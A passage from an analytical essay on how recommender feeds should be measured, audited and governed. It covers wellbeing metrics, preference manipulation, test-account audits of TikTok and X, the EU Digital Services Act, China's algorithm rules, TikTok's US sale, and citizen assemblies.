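| Mental health | B | C | A |
| Knowledge | C | A | B |

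Two of the three measures rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A, so majority rule produces a cycle instead of a consistent ranking. Arrow showed that this problem extends beyond majority rule. With three or more options, no method that uses only the measures' rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking while meeting three modest conditions: if every measure ranks A above B, the overall ranking does too; the overall order of A and B doesn't depend on where the measures rank C; and no single measure always determines the result.

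The same theorem applies if the table shows three equal groups of citizens instead of three measures. An assembly that voted on the rankings two at a time could then end up with any of them, depending on which pair it considered first.

But Arrow's theorem covers only methods that ignore how large the differences are, so it does not show that nobody can measure a good society. A weighted sum uses the sizes and always gives a consistent order, though someone has to decide how much of one good is worth how much of another. The circle also doesn't always arise, since people's opinions often line up along a single scale from one extreme to the other, and majority voting then works well. When there are only two rankings to choose between, as in the first table, there can be no circle, and the whole dispute is over the weights.

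### Feeds that change the people who judge them

Surveys of wellbeing rely on people's own judgement, and a feed can alter that judgement. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that common recommendation algorithms assume that tastes are fixed, even though what people see affects what they like. A system trained to satisfy someone over many months can therefore succeed by finding things they like or by changing their tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) argues that such training gives a system a direct incentive to shift people's preferences. This can happen without any engineer intending it, because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score.

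Suppose a woman would rate a typical documentary 8 out of 10 and a typical prank video 5. There are far more pranks than good documentaries, so the feed gradually moves her towards pranks. A year later she rates documentaries 4 and pranks 7. Watching a prank instead of a documentary is 3 points worse by her old tastes and 3 points better by her new ones. If she takes a satisfaction survey at the end of the year, she will rate the pranks higher. Surveying her a month later won't help, because her tastes have already changed.

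The numbers would look the same for someone who was bored by jazz at first and came to love it, and most people would welcome that change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) explores the objective of keeping everyone's tastes as they were. Such a rule would protect the woman, but it would also prevent the other person from coming to love jazz.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more flexible method. It uses records of past behaviour to predict how a new ranking would change people's tastes, and penalises the ranking if the change goes beyond "safe shifts", such as the way tastes would drift without the system's influence. The method worked in simulations. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) objects that the researchers in practice used random recommendations to define natural drift. It also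 argues that only people's preferences about their own preferences can distinguish a welcome change from manipulation, since the woman might like pranks now but wish she didn't.

A feed could change that wish too. The best available check is probably to ask people when they join what they hope to become more or less interested in, and compare this with their actual interests a year later. The check is imperfect because people often can't foresee what they will be glad to have discovered. And if two randomly chosen groups use different feeds for a year and each ends up preferring its own, their satisfaction gives no reason to choose one feed over the other. The choice would have to rest on one of the other accounts of a good life, such as what each group has learned or can now do.

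### Target, constraint, alarm or evidence

A measure that would make a poor target can still be useful in other ways. Goodhart's law has a stronger effect when people and machines put more effort into changing the number.

Putting a target in the ranking formula optimizes for it most strongly, because the system compares every available item by its predicted score. Predictions of survey answers can be as weak as the 0.2 correlation that one platform reported. If a system picks the top 1% of items by such a prediction, their predicted scores will average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, but the real answers will average only about 0.5 above it (0.2 × 2.7, if both follow a bell curve). Most of the apparent gain is therefore error, but some of it is real, and ordinary error of this kind doesn't make the feed worse. The feed gets worse when people who post learn what raises the predicted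 score and design their posts to raise it. Short questions about individual posts can probably remain useful targets for a while despite this, if the company gives them a modest weight and regularly checks the results against a different measure that it does not train on.

A constraint lets the company pursue another goal as long as the measure stays above a limit. Stray and colleagues' "guardrail" on the diversity of a news feed is an example. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) applies a constraint to individual suggestions about where to go. If the benefit to the traveller is doubtful, the system makes a safer suggestion or none at all. Similarly, a social media feed could stop when there is no good reason to show any of the remaining posts.

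Companies have less reason to game a constraint than a target, because they gain nothing by pushing the measure far above the limit. But a profit-seeking company will let the measure fall right to the limit. If the rule allows each change to worsen mental health by up to 0.02 SD, ten successive changes can worsen it by 0.20 SD without breaking the rule. Regulators could prevent this by requiring companies to compare the current feed with a long-term holdout, a group of users who don't receive the changes, rather than with last month's version.

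When a measure is used as an alarm, a change in it only starts an investigation. This suits mental health and loneliness, where the effects matter a great deal but no formula can score them post by post. The main problem is false alarms. If a platform follows 20 unrelated measures and investigates any that changes significantly at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one alarm even when nothing has happened. Repeating the survey before acting would remove most false alarms. A company that expects an alarm to lead to fines may prefer not to ask questions that could trigger one, which is a reason to have someone else run the survey.

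Measures of trust, institutions, creativity and regard for future people look safe at present for only one of the four uses, as evidence in public debate. Journalists and legislators can compare several slow measures, argue about what caused a change and notice when a number has improved for a bad reason. Companies and governments will still quote whichever figures make them look good, but a public debate can't serve as a training objective for a feed. This use may not stay safe, because measures that succeed as evidence tend to become targets. Economists designed GDP to measure the scale of economic activity, but governments came to treat it as a measure of how well society was doing, which is partly why the UN group was needed.

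## Can outsiders check what a recommender does?

Every position on who should set a feed's goals, except company control, depends on outside checks. A regulator that forbids ranking by viewing time has to be able to find out whether a company has stopped. A user who asks for fewer dieting videos has to trust that the setting works. Others have little reason to believe a platform's claim that it made people less lonely if only the platform has seen the survey. Even supporters of company control expect users and advertisers to notice when a feed gets worse.

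### Test accounts

Researchers can check a feed without the platform's help by opening accounts for invented users, having software watch, like or follow things on those accounts, and recording what the platform recommends. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) calls this a "sock puppet" audit. According to *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), it is the most popular method because it gives researchers the most control and avoids the cost of recruiting people. If two accounts differ only in that one watches left-wing videos and the other right-wing ones, any difference between their feeds that is too large to be chance must come from what they watched.

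For *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers created 25 accounts for imaginary people in their early twenties and trained them on left- or right-leaning channels. To keep other things equal, they paired channels of similar popularity, so that they would not mistake an effect of popularity for an effect of politics. They then looked at about 60 recommended videos per account to confirm that TikTok had picked up the intended leaning.

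A platform may also treat an invented user differently from a real one. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests three years later and got significantly different results, so an audit can be out of date within a few years. Repeating the tests took about nine person-months of work. Watching a video now shaped later recommendations more than liking it or following its author. But TikTok's records on the test accounts suggested that the recommender may have ignored some of their likes and follows, so an audit may also be partly wrong from the start.

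Outsiders need a standard of fairness to judge even a clear result. In May 2025 the campaign group Global Witness reported that TikTok was showing new, politically balanced users in Poland twice as much far-right and nationalist content as centrist and left-wing content. According to Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025), the group argued that right-wing posts tend to attract more likes, shares and comments because they are often provocative. If so, TikTok could have applied the same formula to every party and still produced the tilt. Using more test accounts would measure the tilt more precisely, but it would not settle whether fairness means treating every party's posts by the same formula or giving parties similar exposure.

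### Four accounts in Romania

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's 2024 presidential election, finding that one candidate had received disproportionate exposure online. When Romanians voted again in 2025, the digital-rights group ApTI tested what TikTok, Instagram and Facebook recommended. EDRi's *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity* (2026) describes the study.

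ApTI used four new accounts. Three belonged to supposed adults and followed only the candidates' official accounts. The fourth belonged to a supposed minor and followed only educational and gaming content. The researchers reset the phones to factory settings and switched off GPS and Wi-Fi to give the platforms as little information as possible. They never posted, liked or shared anything.

The adults saw about as much political content from personal accounts they did not follow as from candidates they followed. Romanian law bans campaigning during a silence period just before a vote, but the amount of political content did not fall during that period, and its share rose for some accounts. TikTok and Instagram both showed political posts to the minor. During the silence period, 80% of the posts in the minor's TikTok feed had a political message.

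A user registered as a child, who had shown no interest in politics, got a feed made up mostly of politics at a time when nobody was supposed to be campaigning. This is a serious finding, and one account is enough to establish that it can happen, but provides almost no evidence of how often it does. If only one in twenty such accounts got a feed like this, a researcher who opened a single account would have a 5% chance of finding one. If 25 independently created accounts had all got such feeds, the true share would very probably be above 89%, because at 89% the chance of all 25 getting one is only about 5% (0.89^25). ApTI analysed thousands of posts, but these can't substitute for more accounts, since the posts in one feed all depend on what the system inferred about one user.

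The 80% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. An adult account that followed the same gaming channels would show whether TikTok treated minors differently. We would also need a count of what Romanians posted that weekend to tell whether the feed was more political than their posts overall. The measurement itself may have affected the result, because keeping political videos on screen long enough to classify them adds viewing time, which TikTok could treat as a sign of interest.

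ApTI's evidence does not establish its conclusion that the algorithms constantly overrode users' explicit preferences. Users who follow one candidate haven't asked to see only that candidate, and TikTok's main feed is largely meant to recommend accounts that users don't follow. Accounts that kept receiving political posts after pressing "not interested" on them would have been better evidence.

Test accounts would have been even less useful for explaining what went wrong in 2024. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025) summarises preliminary evidence that a coordinated network of accounts created fake engagement for the candidate, that at least one influencer campaign was undisclosed, and that supporters used paid gifts on livestreams to amplify political content. Researchers using test accounts could have seen that his videos were widely recommended, but to find out whether their popularity was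 real, they would have needed TikTok's own records of who liked the videos, when, and from which devices. The European Commission's investigation into TikTok's handling of these risks was still under way when EDRi published ApTI's findings in February 2026.

### Records from real people

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using real people's histories. Test accounts in misinformation studies often watch nothing but misinformation, which hardly anyone does, so *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* recruited people and measured how much election misinformation YouTube showed them. Users can also donate the records that a platform holds on them. *AutoLike* (2025), which reviews earlier audits, describes a study of real TikTok data that put the share of personalised videos at 30% to 50%. That study found that liking and following had the most influence, whereas the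 test accounts in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* showed the opposite. TikTok may have changed between the two studies, but if it discounts likes from accounts that look automated, only real users' data can show how likes affect recommendations.

People who donate data are volunteers, and probably more curious or more suspicious than most users. Their records also include only what the system showed them, not what it left out. Commercial records of web browsing cover far more people (one study of Facebook's feed in 2020 used a million households), but they include only the pages people opened, not the posts they scrolled past.

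Browser extensions, like the one researchers used to test less hostile feeds on X, record every post as it appears, but they don't capture what people see on phones, where most scrolling happens.

Companies can also threaten to sue. Mozilla's *Layered oversight and scrutiny* says that researchers who scrape data or open test accounts often risk legal action, which discourages others, and it calls for a legal safe harbour for research in the public interest. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025) defends its use of test accounts by arguing that terms of service forbidding automated access do not necessarily rule out collecting public data for research. Mozilla also notes that research has concentrated on the platforms that are easiest to study. A company that shares nothing may therefore look better than it should because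 fewer people have studied it.

### Independence by permission

The 2020 Meta experiments relied on Meta to change people's feeds. Michael Wagner, a communication scholar at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur and published his report, "Independence by permission", in *Science* in 2023. He considered the studies rigorous but did not think the project should be a model for later ones.

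His main reason was that the outside academics had the final say over the analysis but could not ask for a measure they had never heard of. Meta's data and code are so complicated that only its staff knew what was there, and a company has no clear incentive to volunteer everything. Facebook's emergency changes to the ranked feed that autumn are an example of this problem.

The need for companies' permission can also bias the evidence before any study begins. If companies agree only to experiments whose results they expect to find acceptable, the published findings can be misleading as a whole even if each one is correct. There is no evidence that Meta knew in 2020 how its experiments would turn out, but it chose to allow them and can refuse to allow more.

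These are reasons to want a different arrangement, but the results are still worth keeping. An independent team with a browser extension could not have changed the feeds of 23,000 people on their phones for three months. Somebody other than the company should give permission for such studies, which is what the Digital Services Act (DSA) tries to arrange.

### The European record so far

The first public risk reports under the DSA appeared in late 2024. Szymielewicz's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* describes a joint response by civil society groups, which found that the reports relied heavily on recycled material, made unsubstantiated claims about safeguards, and concentrated on content moderation while neglecting risks from the design of the service. TikTok's 2025 report had a similar fault, citing video removals as evidence about rabbit holes.

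Auditors have had trouble getting evidence, as KPMG did with TikTok's settings. KPMG deserves credit for saying so, but readers learn only that it does not know whether the settings worked. Mozilla says a meaningful audit requires that independent auditors have the access they need and publish the results. The DSA requires both, but in this case the auditors published their results without getting the access they needed.

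Researchers have struggled to get even public material, such as posts and their like counts. EUobserver reported that on 24 October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to data. Jan Penfrat of EDRi welcomed the findings but pointed out that the Commission had still not finished its case against X, which began in 2023.

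That decision came six weeks later, on 5 December, when the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches, as Bekavac and Mayer recount. X had sold a blue checkmark that looked like proof of identity but required only a subscription, its archive of advertisements did not meet the requirements, and it had not given researchers the access it owed them. None of the breaches concerned how X ranks posts. The Commission has since opened a separate investigation into the risks of Grok, the company's language model, which X has been building into its ranking and moderation.

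Researchers could not request non-public data until 29 October 2025, when the new access rules took effect. Regulators have 80 working days to decide, so even a request made on the first day could have waited until late February 2026. The scheme has therefore had only months to produce research, too little time to finish a study of a year's effects. Szymielewicz describes both the audits and researchers' access as "in their infancy" and is unsure how good the data will be. It is also untested whether researchers can obtain source code, which Bekavac and Mayer note the law neither mentions nor excludes.

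### What X has published

X has voluntarily gone much further than its rivals in publishing code. A review of 176 algorithm audits, cited by Bekavac and Mayer, found only one that inspected source code directly, and it looked at news apps. X's releases are therefore the best available test of what outsiders can learn from code.

| Release | What X published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the ranking code, and some weights in accompanying documentation | Trained models, data, live settings |
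| September 2025 | A rebuilt system that uses labels from Grok | Trained models, Grok's instructions, the values of the weights |
| January 2026 | A new system built around a Grok-like model | The full trained model, its training data, the weights |
| August 2026 | The weights, more filters, and the code that trains the model | The model trained on users' data, and the Grok systems that predict rule-breaking |

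In 2023 Messing saw no sign that Twitter's published code was fake, but called it highly redacted. CSMaP's *Twitter's Transparency Theater* adds that Musk had meanwhile fired the teams responsible for transparency and shut down the interface through which researchers collected data. Researchers could therefore read part of the code but had lost much of their access to data on its results.

X released the code for its recommendation algorithm in January 2026. It withheld the weights "for security reasons", although it had disclosed some of them in 2023. The computer scientist John Thickstun told Engadget that the release gave a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use it for the auditing it seemed to make possible (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

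That judgement is too harsh for the releases as a whole. Bekavac and Mayer's audit of the 2025 code found that Grok could label each post's political inclination as left, right or neutral, which users had not known. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer confirmed that no published filter, ranking step or model input uses it. But the system can also count how many posts of each kind a particular user receives. The code does not show whether that logging is switched on or what X does with the counts, but researchers can now ask for those specific records.

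The audit also showed that the explicit boost paying subscribers received in 2023 no longer runs, but the ranking model still takes the author's verification status as an input. To find out whether this affects a post's score, somebody would have to score the same posts with and without the checkmark, which requires the trained model.

Code can also mislead. The 2025 release still contained files from 2023 that the new system doesn't use, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. A reader who found those filters might have reported them as a scandal, even though X no longer runs them. Bekavac and Mayer avoided this mistake by keeping only the code connected to the finished timeline.

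The release of 13 August 2026 filled many of the gaps. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists working weights, the code that trains and runs the ranking model, and synthetic data with smaller versions that people can run on their own computers. Keith Coleman, X's vice-president of product, said that outsiders could run the ranker themselves, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that researchers with early access had already trained and run the scoring system.

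But a model trained on invented data learns the patterns in that data, so it cannot show whether X's own model has learned to favour subscribers, angry posts or one political party. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, says that the live model's trained parameters are absent and that X blanked out several cutoffs for severe content.

X also began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where some users can see which labels X has attached to their account or posts in the past month. This is useful because some labels, Antipov explains, keep a post out of strangers' recommendations but leave it visible to followers, so its author might never notice. These users can now learn that X labelled a post as spam, but they can't check whether the label was fair. Kumari reports that X keeps the Grok systems that predict rule-breaking private to stop spammers from evading them.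 X could add to the page the predictions it used to rank each post in a user's own feed. Volunteers could then combine those predictions with the published weights to recalculate the scores and see whether they match the order on the screen.

Nobody outside X can yet confirm that the published code is the code it runs. On 15 July 2026 Musk promised to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Running the scoring system elsewhere cannot confirm it, because a working program can still differ from the one X uses. An inspector would have to take a random sample of real feeds, run the recorded inputs through the published code with the live model, and check whether the same posts ranked highest. The inputs would have to include Grok's stored labels, since a language model may label the same post differently the second time.

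Access to the code is most useful once another method has found a problem. Bekavac and Mayer cite a test-account study in which new accounts on X received a right-leaning feed during the 2024 American election campaign. Researchers could not tell from the accounts whether the tilt came from how X selected posts to rank, the ranking weights or the advantages given to paying subscribers. An auditor with the code, the live settings and the model could switch each of these off in turn.

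### Checking a claim about long-term value

If a company announces that its feed now serves long-term value, meaning what users want on reflection, an outsider could test that claim without seeing any code. The test would require much less information than X has published, but it would include some things that X has not provided.

The company would first have to commit to a prediction, for example that people with the new feed will be more satisfied after a year than people with the old one. Otherwise it could look through a hundred results and announce only the best one. Someone independent would then have to assign people to the two groups at random, or at least receive the full list of who was in each group before the trial began. The outsider would also need a sample of what each group saw, with the dates of any changes, to confirm that the feeds differed as the company described.

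The list matters because dissatisfied people leave. In this invented example, satisfaction runs from 0 to 10:

| | New feed | Old feed |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Still using the platform after a year | 700 | 900 |
| Average satisfaction of those who stayed | 7.4 | 7.0 |
| Average satisfaction of those who left | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Average satisfaction of everyone assigned | 6.1 | 6.6 |

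A survey inside the app would reach only the people who stayed, so the new feed would look better even though it does worse when everyone is included. An outside body would therefore have to survey people by email or telephone, whether or not they still used the platform, and publish how many answered in each group.

This is the minimum needed to test the claim. If the claim proved false, investigators would need the weights, the ranking teams' targets and the results of shorter tests to find out why. Those would also help catch a company that gave the trial group a better feed than it meant to give everyone else, although repeating the survey after the launch would be the surest protection.

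European researchers can already ask for the results of A/B tests, but only for tests a company has run. A company that moved all its users to a new feed on the same day would have no comparison group to disclose, and nobody could create one afterwards.

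## Who has the right to choose the goals?

A year-long trial might show that a new feed makes people better informed but lonelier. Even if auditors confirmed both results, somebody would still have to decide whether to keep the feed. Owners, governments, experts and individual users all have some claim to make that choice, as do citizens deciding together.

| Who chooses | Who can hold them to account | What they know best | Who might capture them | What people who disagree can do |
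|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Shareholders, customers, courts | The ranking system and its test results | Advertisers, or a government that can hurt the business | Leave, probably without their friends |
| Governments | Voters and courts | Harm across a whole society | The party in power | Vote, sue or campaign |
| Experts | Whoever appoints them | The evidence | Funders, or a shared professional outlook | Publish a rebuttal |
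| Users, one by one | Nobody, for harm to others | Their own wishes | Whoever designs the default | Choose another ranking |
| Citizens together | Nobody can vote them out | Ordinary life, plus what organisers teach them | Whoever writes the question and the briefing | Argue and vote against |

Owners are often less accountable than the table suggests. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, controls Meta through shares with extra votes (Justice Department, *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act*, 2026). American law may also protect an owner's ranking as editorial judgement, whether or not the ranking is wise.

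Experts can say whether a survey question predicts depression, but they have no special authority on how much loneliness to accept in return for a better-informed public, because that is a judgment about how much each one matters. Letting individuals choose the goals leaves the most room for disagreement, but it does little about harm to other people. Governments and assemblies can deal with that harm, though they usually impose one answer on everybody.

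### China's rules of 2022

China's government sets some of the goals itself. Four agencies, coordinated by the internet regulator, issued rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect on 1 March 2022. Much of the text, available in English as DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), resembles EU rules. Companies may not build models that lead users into addiction or overspending. They must explain the purpose and main workings of their algorithms, and let users switch off personalised recommendations and delete the tags the system uses to describe them.

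Other articles direct what people see. Article 6 requires companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy". The rules define neither phrase, so officials can decide what counts. Article 11 requires companies to display material with mainstream values on front pages, lists of popular searches and pop-up windows. Companies may carry news only from outlets within a range set by the state. Article 14 forbids them to manipulate lists of popular topics or use algorithms to influence public opinion. Together, the articles require companies to steer opinion for the state's purposes while forbidding them to do so for their own.

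A service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people must register its algorithm within ten working days of launch, submit a self-assessment and undergo a security assessment. Officials can inspect the service and set a deadline for fixing problems. For many breaches, a company that refuses to comply faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000) and a temporary halt to new content. The fine is trivial for a large platform, but the halt is serious because a feed depends on new content. These fines do not apply to the duty to spread positive energy, which Article 32 leaves to other laws to enforce.

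Officials also have influence that doesn't depend on penalties. According to Legis1, a firm backed by the internet regulator has a 1% stake and a board seat in a company that holds licences to some of the core Chinese technology of ByteDance, TikTok's founder. A list of fines would be a poor measure of how far the state shapes feeds, because a company that obeys in advance doesn't get fined.

CSIS's *规范算法推荐 发展科技法理*, a translated Chinese commentary, presents the rules as a response to widespread public concern and the first of their kind in the world. The concern about addiction is real, and other governments share it. But under these rules, anyone who thinks officials have misused their power over feeds can complain only to the departments that hold that power. The Chinese case therefore gives good reason to oppose letting a government promote vaguely defined good content with nobody independent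 to overrule it, but little reason to oppose a ban on addictive design.

### Who controls TikTok's American feed

The United States government has helped decide who controls a feed, although it has no rule about positive energy. In 2024 Congress required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or have the app banned, partly because China's government might use the algorithm to influence Americans. The law also barred any continuing "operational relationship" with ByteDance, including cooperation on the recommendation algorithm.

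A joint venture took over TikTok's US operations in January 2026. According to the investment firm Silver Lake's copy of the announcement, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the investment fund MGX each hold 15%, ByteDance keeps 19.9%, and other investors own the rest. The venture decides on moderation, and retrains, tests and updates the algorithm on American users' data. TikTok's global business keeps certain commercial activities, including advertising.

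ByteDance still owns the intellectual property in the algorithm and licenses it to the venture, according to Legis1. China's government also had a say because ByteDance needed its permission to export the technology, as Internet Governance Project's *Identity Politics* (2025) explained before the deal closed. Open Terms Archive's *The TikTok saga* argues that Oracle can audit the algorithm but cannot change it alone or block updates that come from ByteDance's intellectual property.

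Markey (2026), a senator who had opposed the 2024 law, wrote to the venture in May that the licence was the kind of relationship Congress had meant to end. He asked whether ByteDance had handed over a single copy of the code or would continue to supervise it. He also doubted the safeguards. A Justice Department official had earlier cited Oracle's estimate that reviewing TikTok's two billion lines of code would take three years, and warned that such a review could not show whether the platform would use its features for harmless purposes.

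In July the Justice Department nevertheless concluded that the venture operates independently of ByteDance. It was deciding whether federal employees could have TikTok on their work phones, and it relied for the facts on a letter from the venture's chief lawyer, so its conclusion is weak evidence about who controls the feed. Some engineers have challenged the government's approval of the sale in court, but the department argues that they filed too late and have suffered no injury that would entitle them to sue (Foretek (2026), in *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*). If the judges agree, the case will end without a ruling on whether the sale met the law's conditions.

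Retraining does not by itself change a feed's objective either. A model trained only on Americans' data can still maximise viewing time, and the announcement of the venture does not include a goal for the feed. Congress and the president decided which owners were acceptable but left those owners to choose the goal.

The sale also shifted fears about political influence from China to the United States. President Trump, who orchestrated the deal, credits TikTok with helping him win in 2024 (The Straits Times' *White House lifts curbs on TikTok use on US government devices*). Within days of the transfer, users complained that videos criticising him or his immigration agents were getting few or no views. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said his office had confirmed instances of suppression and asked the state's justice department to review them. TikTok said a power cut at a data centre had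 caused some creators' view counts to show as zero (Los Angeles Times' *As Newsom slams suppression of anti-Trump content, TikTok blames a technical glitch* (2026)). Thousands of users reported faults that Monday and only about 300 the next morning, which fits TikTok's account but doesn't rule out suppression.

Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, looked for suppression that April. Every hour for nearly four weeks, they recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three issues: Trump, immigration enforcement, and Israel and Palestine. They divided each video's views by its account's follower count. When they treated tens of thousands of hourly readings as independent, they found a gap between the sides that chance would produce less than once in 10^140 tries.

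But 99 readings of the same video's view count are not 99 independent pieces of evidence. When the researchers compared accounts instead of readings, the gap disappeared. The side that had looked suppressed also had larger accounts, and an account with ten million followers needs a hundred times as many views as one with 100,000 to get the same score. Posts against Trump and in support of Palestinians drew more reactions per view.

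This is good evidence against heavy, continuing suppression of either side on Trump or on Israel and Palestine. It is of little use for judging the January complaints, many of which concerned immigration enforcement, because the accounts posted too few videos on that subject to analyse. The researchers could also have missed a small effect, and they started after the transfer, so they had no earlier data for comparison.

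### Is the Digital Services Act censorship?

The Trump administration accuses Europe of using the DSA to control American speech. In late December 2025 it imposed visa restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, and several campaigners against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them "agents of the global censorship-industrial complex" and said that European ideologues had organised to make American platforms punish views they opposed. Kaye (2026), a law professor and former UN investigator on freedom of expression, replies in *The Trump Lie About Europe and Why it Matters* that Europe neither censors nor discriminates between viewpoints.

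The European Commission says it is protecting voters' choices from interference. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier, discussing the investigation into TikTok and Romania's annulled election, said the Commission did not care who won elections. It only wanted citizens to decide, without any technology executive intervening because of personal preferences. But according to Știrile ProTV's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok după alegerile din România*, he also said the Commission would of course prefer "a European party" to win. Although he immediately repeated that it did not care, an enforcer that wants people to trust its neutrality would do better not to mention a preference.

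The Commission's record so far gives Rubio little support. By early December 2026, it had made 20 preliminary findings under the DSA and fined three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *EU-Strafe droht*. The larger fines went to two Chinese online retailers, AliExpress (€550 million) and Temu (€200 million). X's smaller fine was unrelated to the opinions in its posts. The risk reports that the DSA requires must also address freedom of expression (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

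Rubio's charge is stronger as a warning about the future. The DSA covers a broad category of risks, those to elections and public debate, and the Commission both investigates a company and decides whether to fine it. A company facing a large fine might change its ranking to please officials even if they never ordered it to. The Commission recently closed one case against Facebook and Instagram after Meta made concessions, including easier reporting of illegal content. Such settlements can fix a problem years sooner than a court can, but outsiders would find it hard to detect political pressure in the negotiations.

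The Commission's orders about ranking would be easier to defend if they ignored what posts say, as its demand that TikTok stop recommending videos by viewing time does. An order to reduce "harm to public debate" would leave much more to the judgement of whoever enforced it.

### Assemblies chosen by lottery

Aviv Ovadya, one of the researchers behind bridging-based ranking, wants to take divisive decisions away from both chief executives and politicians. *Towards Platform Democracy*, a Belfer Center working paper that sets out his proposal, suggests that a "platform assembly" of ordinary people could decide questions such as what recommendation engines should reward. In a talk of the same title, Ovadya (2022) said that one of his motives was to let people determine for themselves whether ranking should help bridge divides.

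The working paper's example concerns political advertising on Facebook in the United States. Meta would pay an independent organiser a fixed sum and commit in advance to a way of responding. The organiser would invite all American users to volunteer, then draw about 100 by lottery so that the group resembled the population. Members would be paid to spend one to three weekends learning from experts, politicians and campaigners, and at least one more debating proposals and voting.

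Meta could promise to carry out any recommendation that wins more than 70% of the vote, to explain publicly why it rejected any other that wins more than 50%, or both. The high threshold reduces the risk that a recommendation passes because of who happened to be selected. Suppose 60% of all users would support a proposal after receiving the same briefing as the members. If members were a simple random sample and voted independently, fewer than 2% of 100-member assemblies would give it more than 70 votes. But the threshold also favours the company, which can keep its existing policy unless more than 70% of members vote for a change.

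Assemblies have worked on national questions as hard as these, including abortion in Ireland and nuclear power in South Korea. They also avoid the low turnout that ruined Facebook's early experiment with user referendums. However, a lottery among volunteers still leaves out people who would never volunteer, and the choice of question can matter more than the vote. For example, an assembly asked how to reduce anger in a feed has no chance to say that its members would rather have less of the feed.

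### What Meta's forums decided

Meta has tried something similar without the advance commitment. From February to April 2022 it paid the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy, to run three online assemblies with about 250 Facebook users from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. The organisers looked for people broadly representative of Facebook's users. Participants considered what to do about climate change posts that may mislead people but contain no claim a fact-checker could disprove.

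Participants voted on four options: informing users, reducing the posts' spread, banning the posts, or doing nothing. All three assemblies preferred informing users, for example with warnings or labels. The Behavioural Insights Team reported that people generally opposed moving the posts down the feed because they thought it would reduce discussion. This is the closest any of Meta's forums has come to judging how posts should be ranked, and it should worry supporters of demoting bad content. The finding is not very firm, though, because the organisers gave participants no evidence on how well each option works, and some participants struggled to tell misleading posts from false ones.

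Meta was not bound by the vote. At first it would not tell a journalist what the groups had decided, only that its staff were considering the results, as Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* reported. It later said that the lessons had informed several projects, such as a tool for attaching climate information to comments. Those projects were already under way, so it's hard to tell whether the assemblies changed anything.

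Meta's *Improving People’s Experiences Through Community Forums* (2022) then announced "a new method for making decisions" and a far larger forum on bullying in virtual reality. Fourteen survey firms recruited more than 6,300 people in 32 countries, who deliberated in 23 languages over a weekend. A control group of similar size answered the same questionnaires without deliberating.

The main question was how far a platform should police private spaces that people join by consent. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll® Announced by Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab* gives the results:

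| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Let platforms have access to video from private spaces | 59% | 71% |
| Make spaces with repeated bullying less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Remove such spaces altogether | 39% | 43% |

The forum's participants evidently changed their minds, and they distinguished between mild and severe measures. Afterwards, 79% were confident that Meta would take the results seriously. Meta now cites a tool called mute assist as its example of the forum's influence. The tool automatically detects speech in public worlds, although the forum's central question was about private worlds.

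Meta has held four more forums since then, with between 503 and 1,545 participants each. They covered generative AI, AI agents and wearable devices, but not how Meta's feeds rank posts. The company says that the forums "inform" its decisions, and it chooses which decisions they inform. The forums show that thousands of strangers can discuss a platform's rules sensibly, but not how Meta would respond if they wanted something that would cost it money.

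### Dividing the power

Each decision-maker is better at some parts of the job than at others, so it makes sense to divide the work. Khalil (2024), in *Overcoming digital threats to democracy*, suggests "platform councils" of users and technical experts, through which companies, governments and users would share responsibility for moderation and access. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance* likewise presents deliberation as an addition to representative government, not a replacement.

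Under this division, a legislature might set limits on ranking that apply to every viewpoint, such as a duty to honour a user's "not interested". An independent body would choose the measures and run the surveys, so that a company cannot pick flattering questions. An assembly would decide how to trade one measure against another, for example how much loneliness to accept for a better-informed public. The company would design whatever ranking it likes within those bounds, and users could adjust their own feeds or choose a different one.

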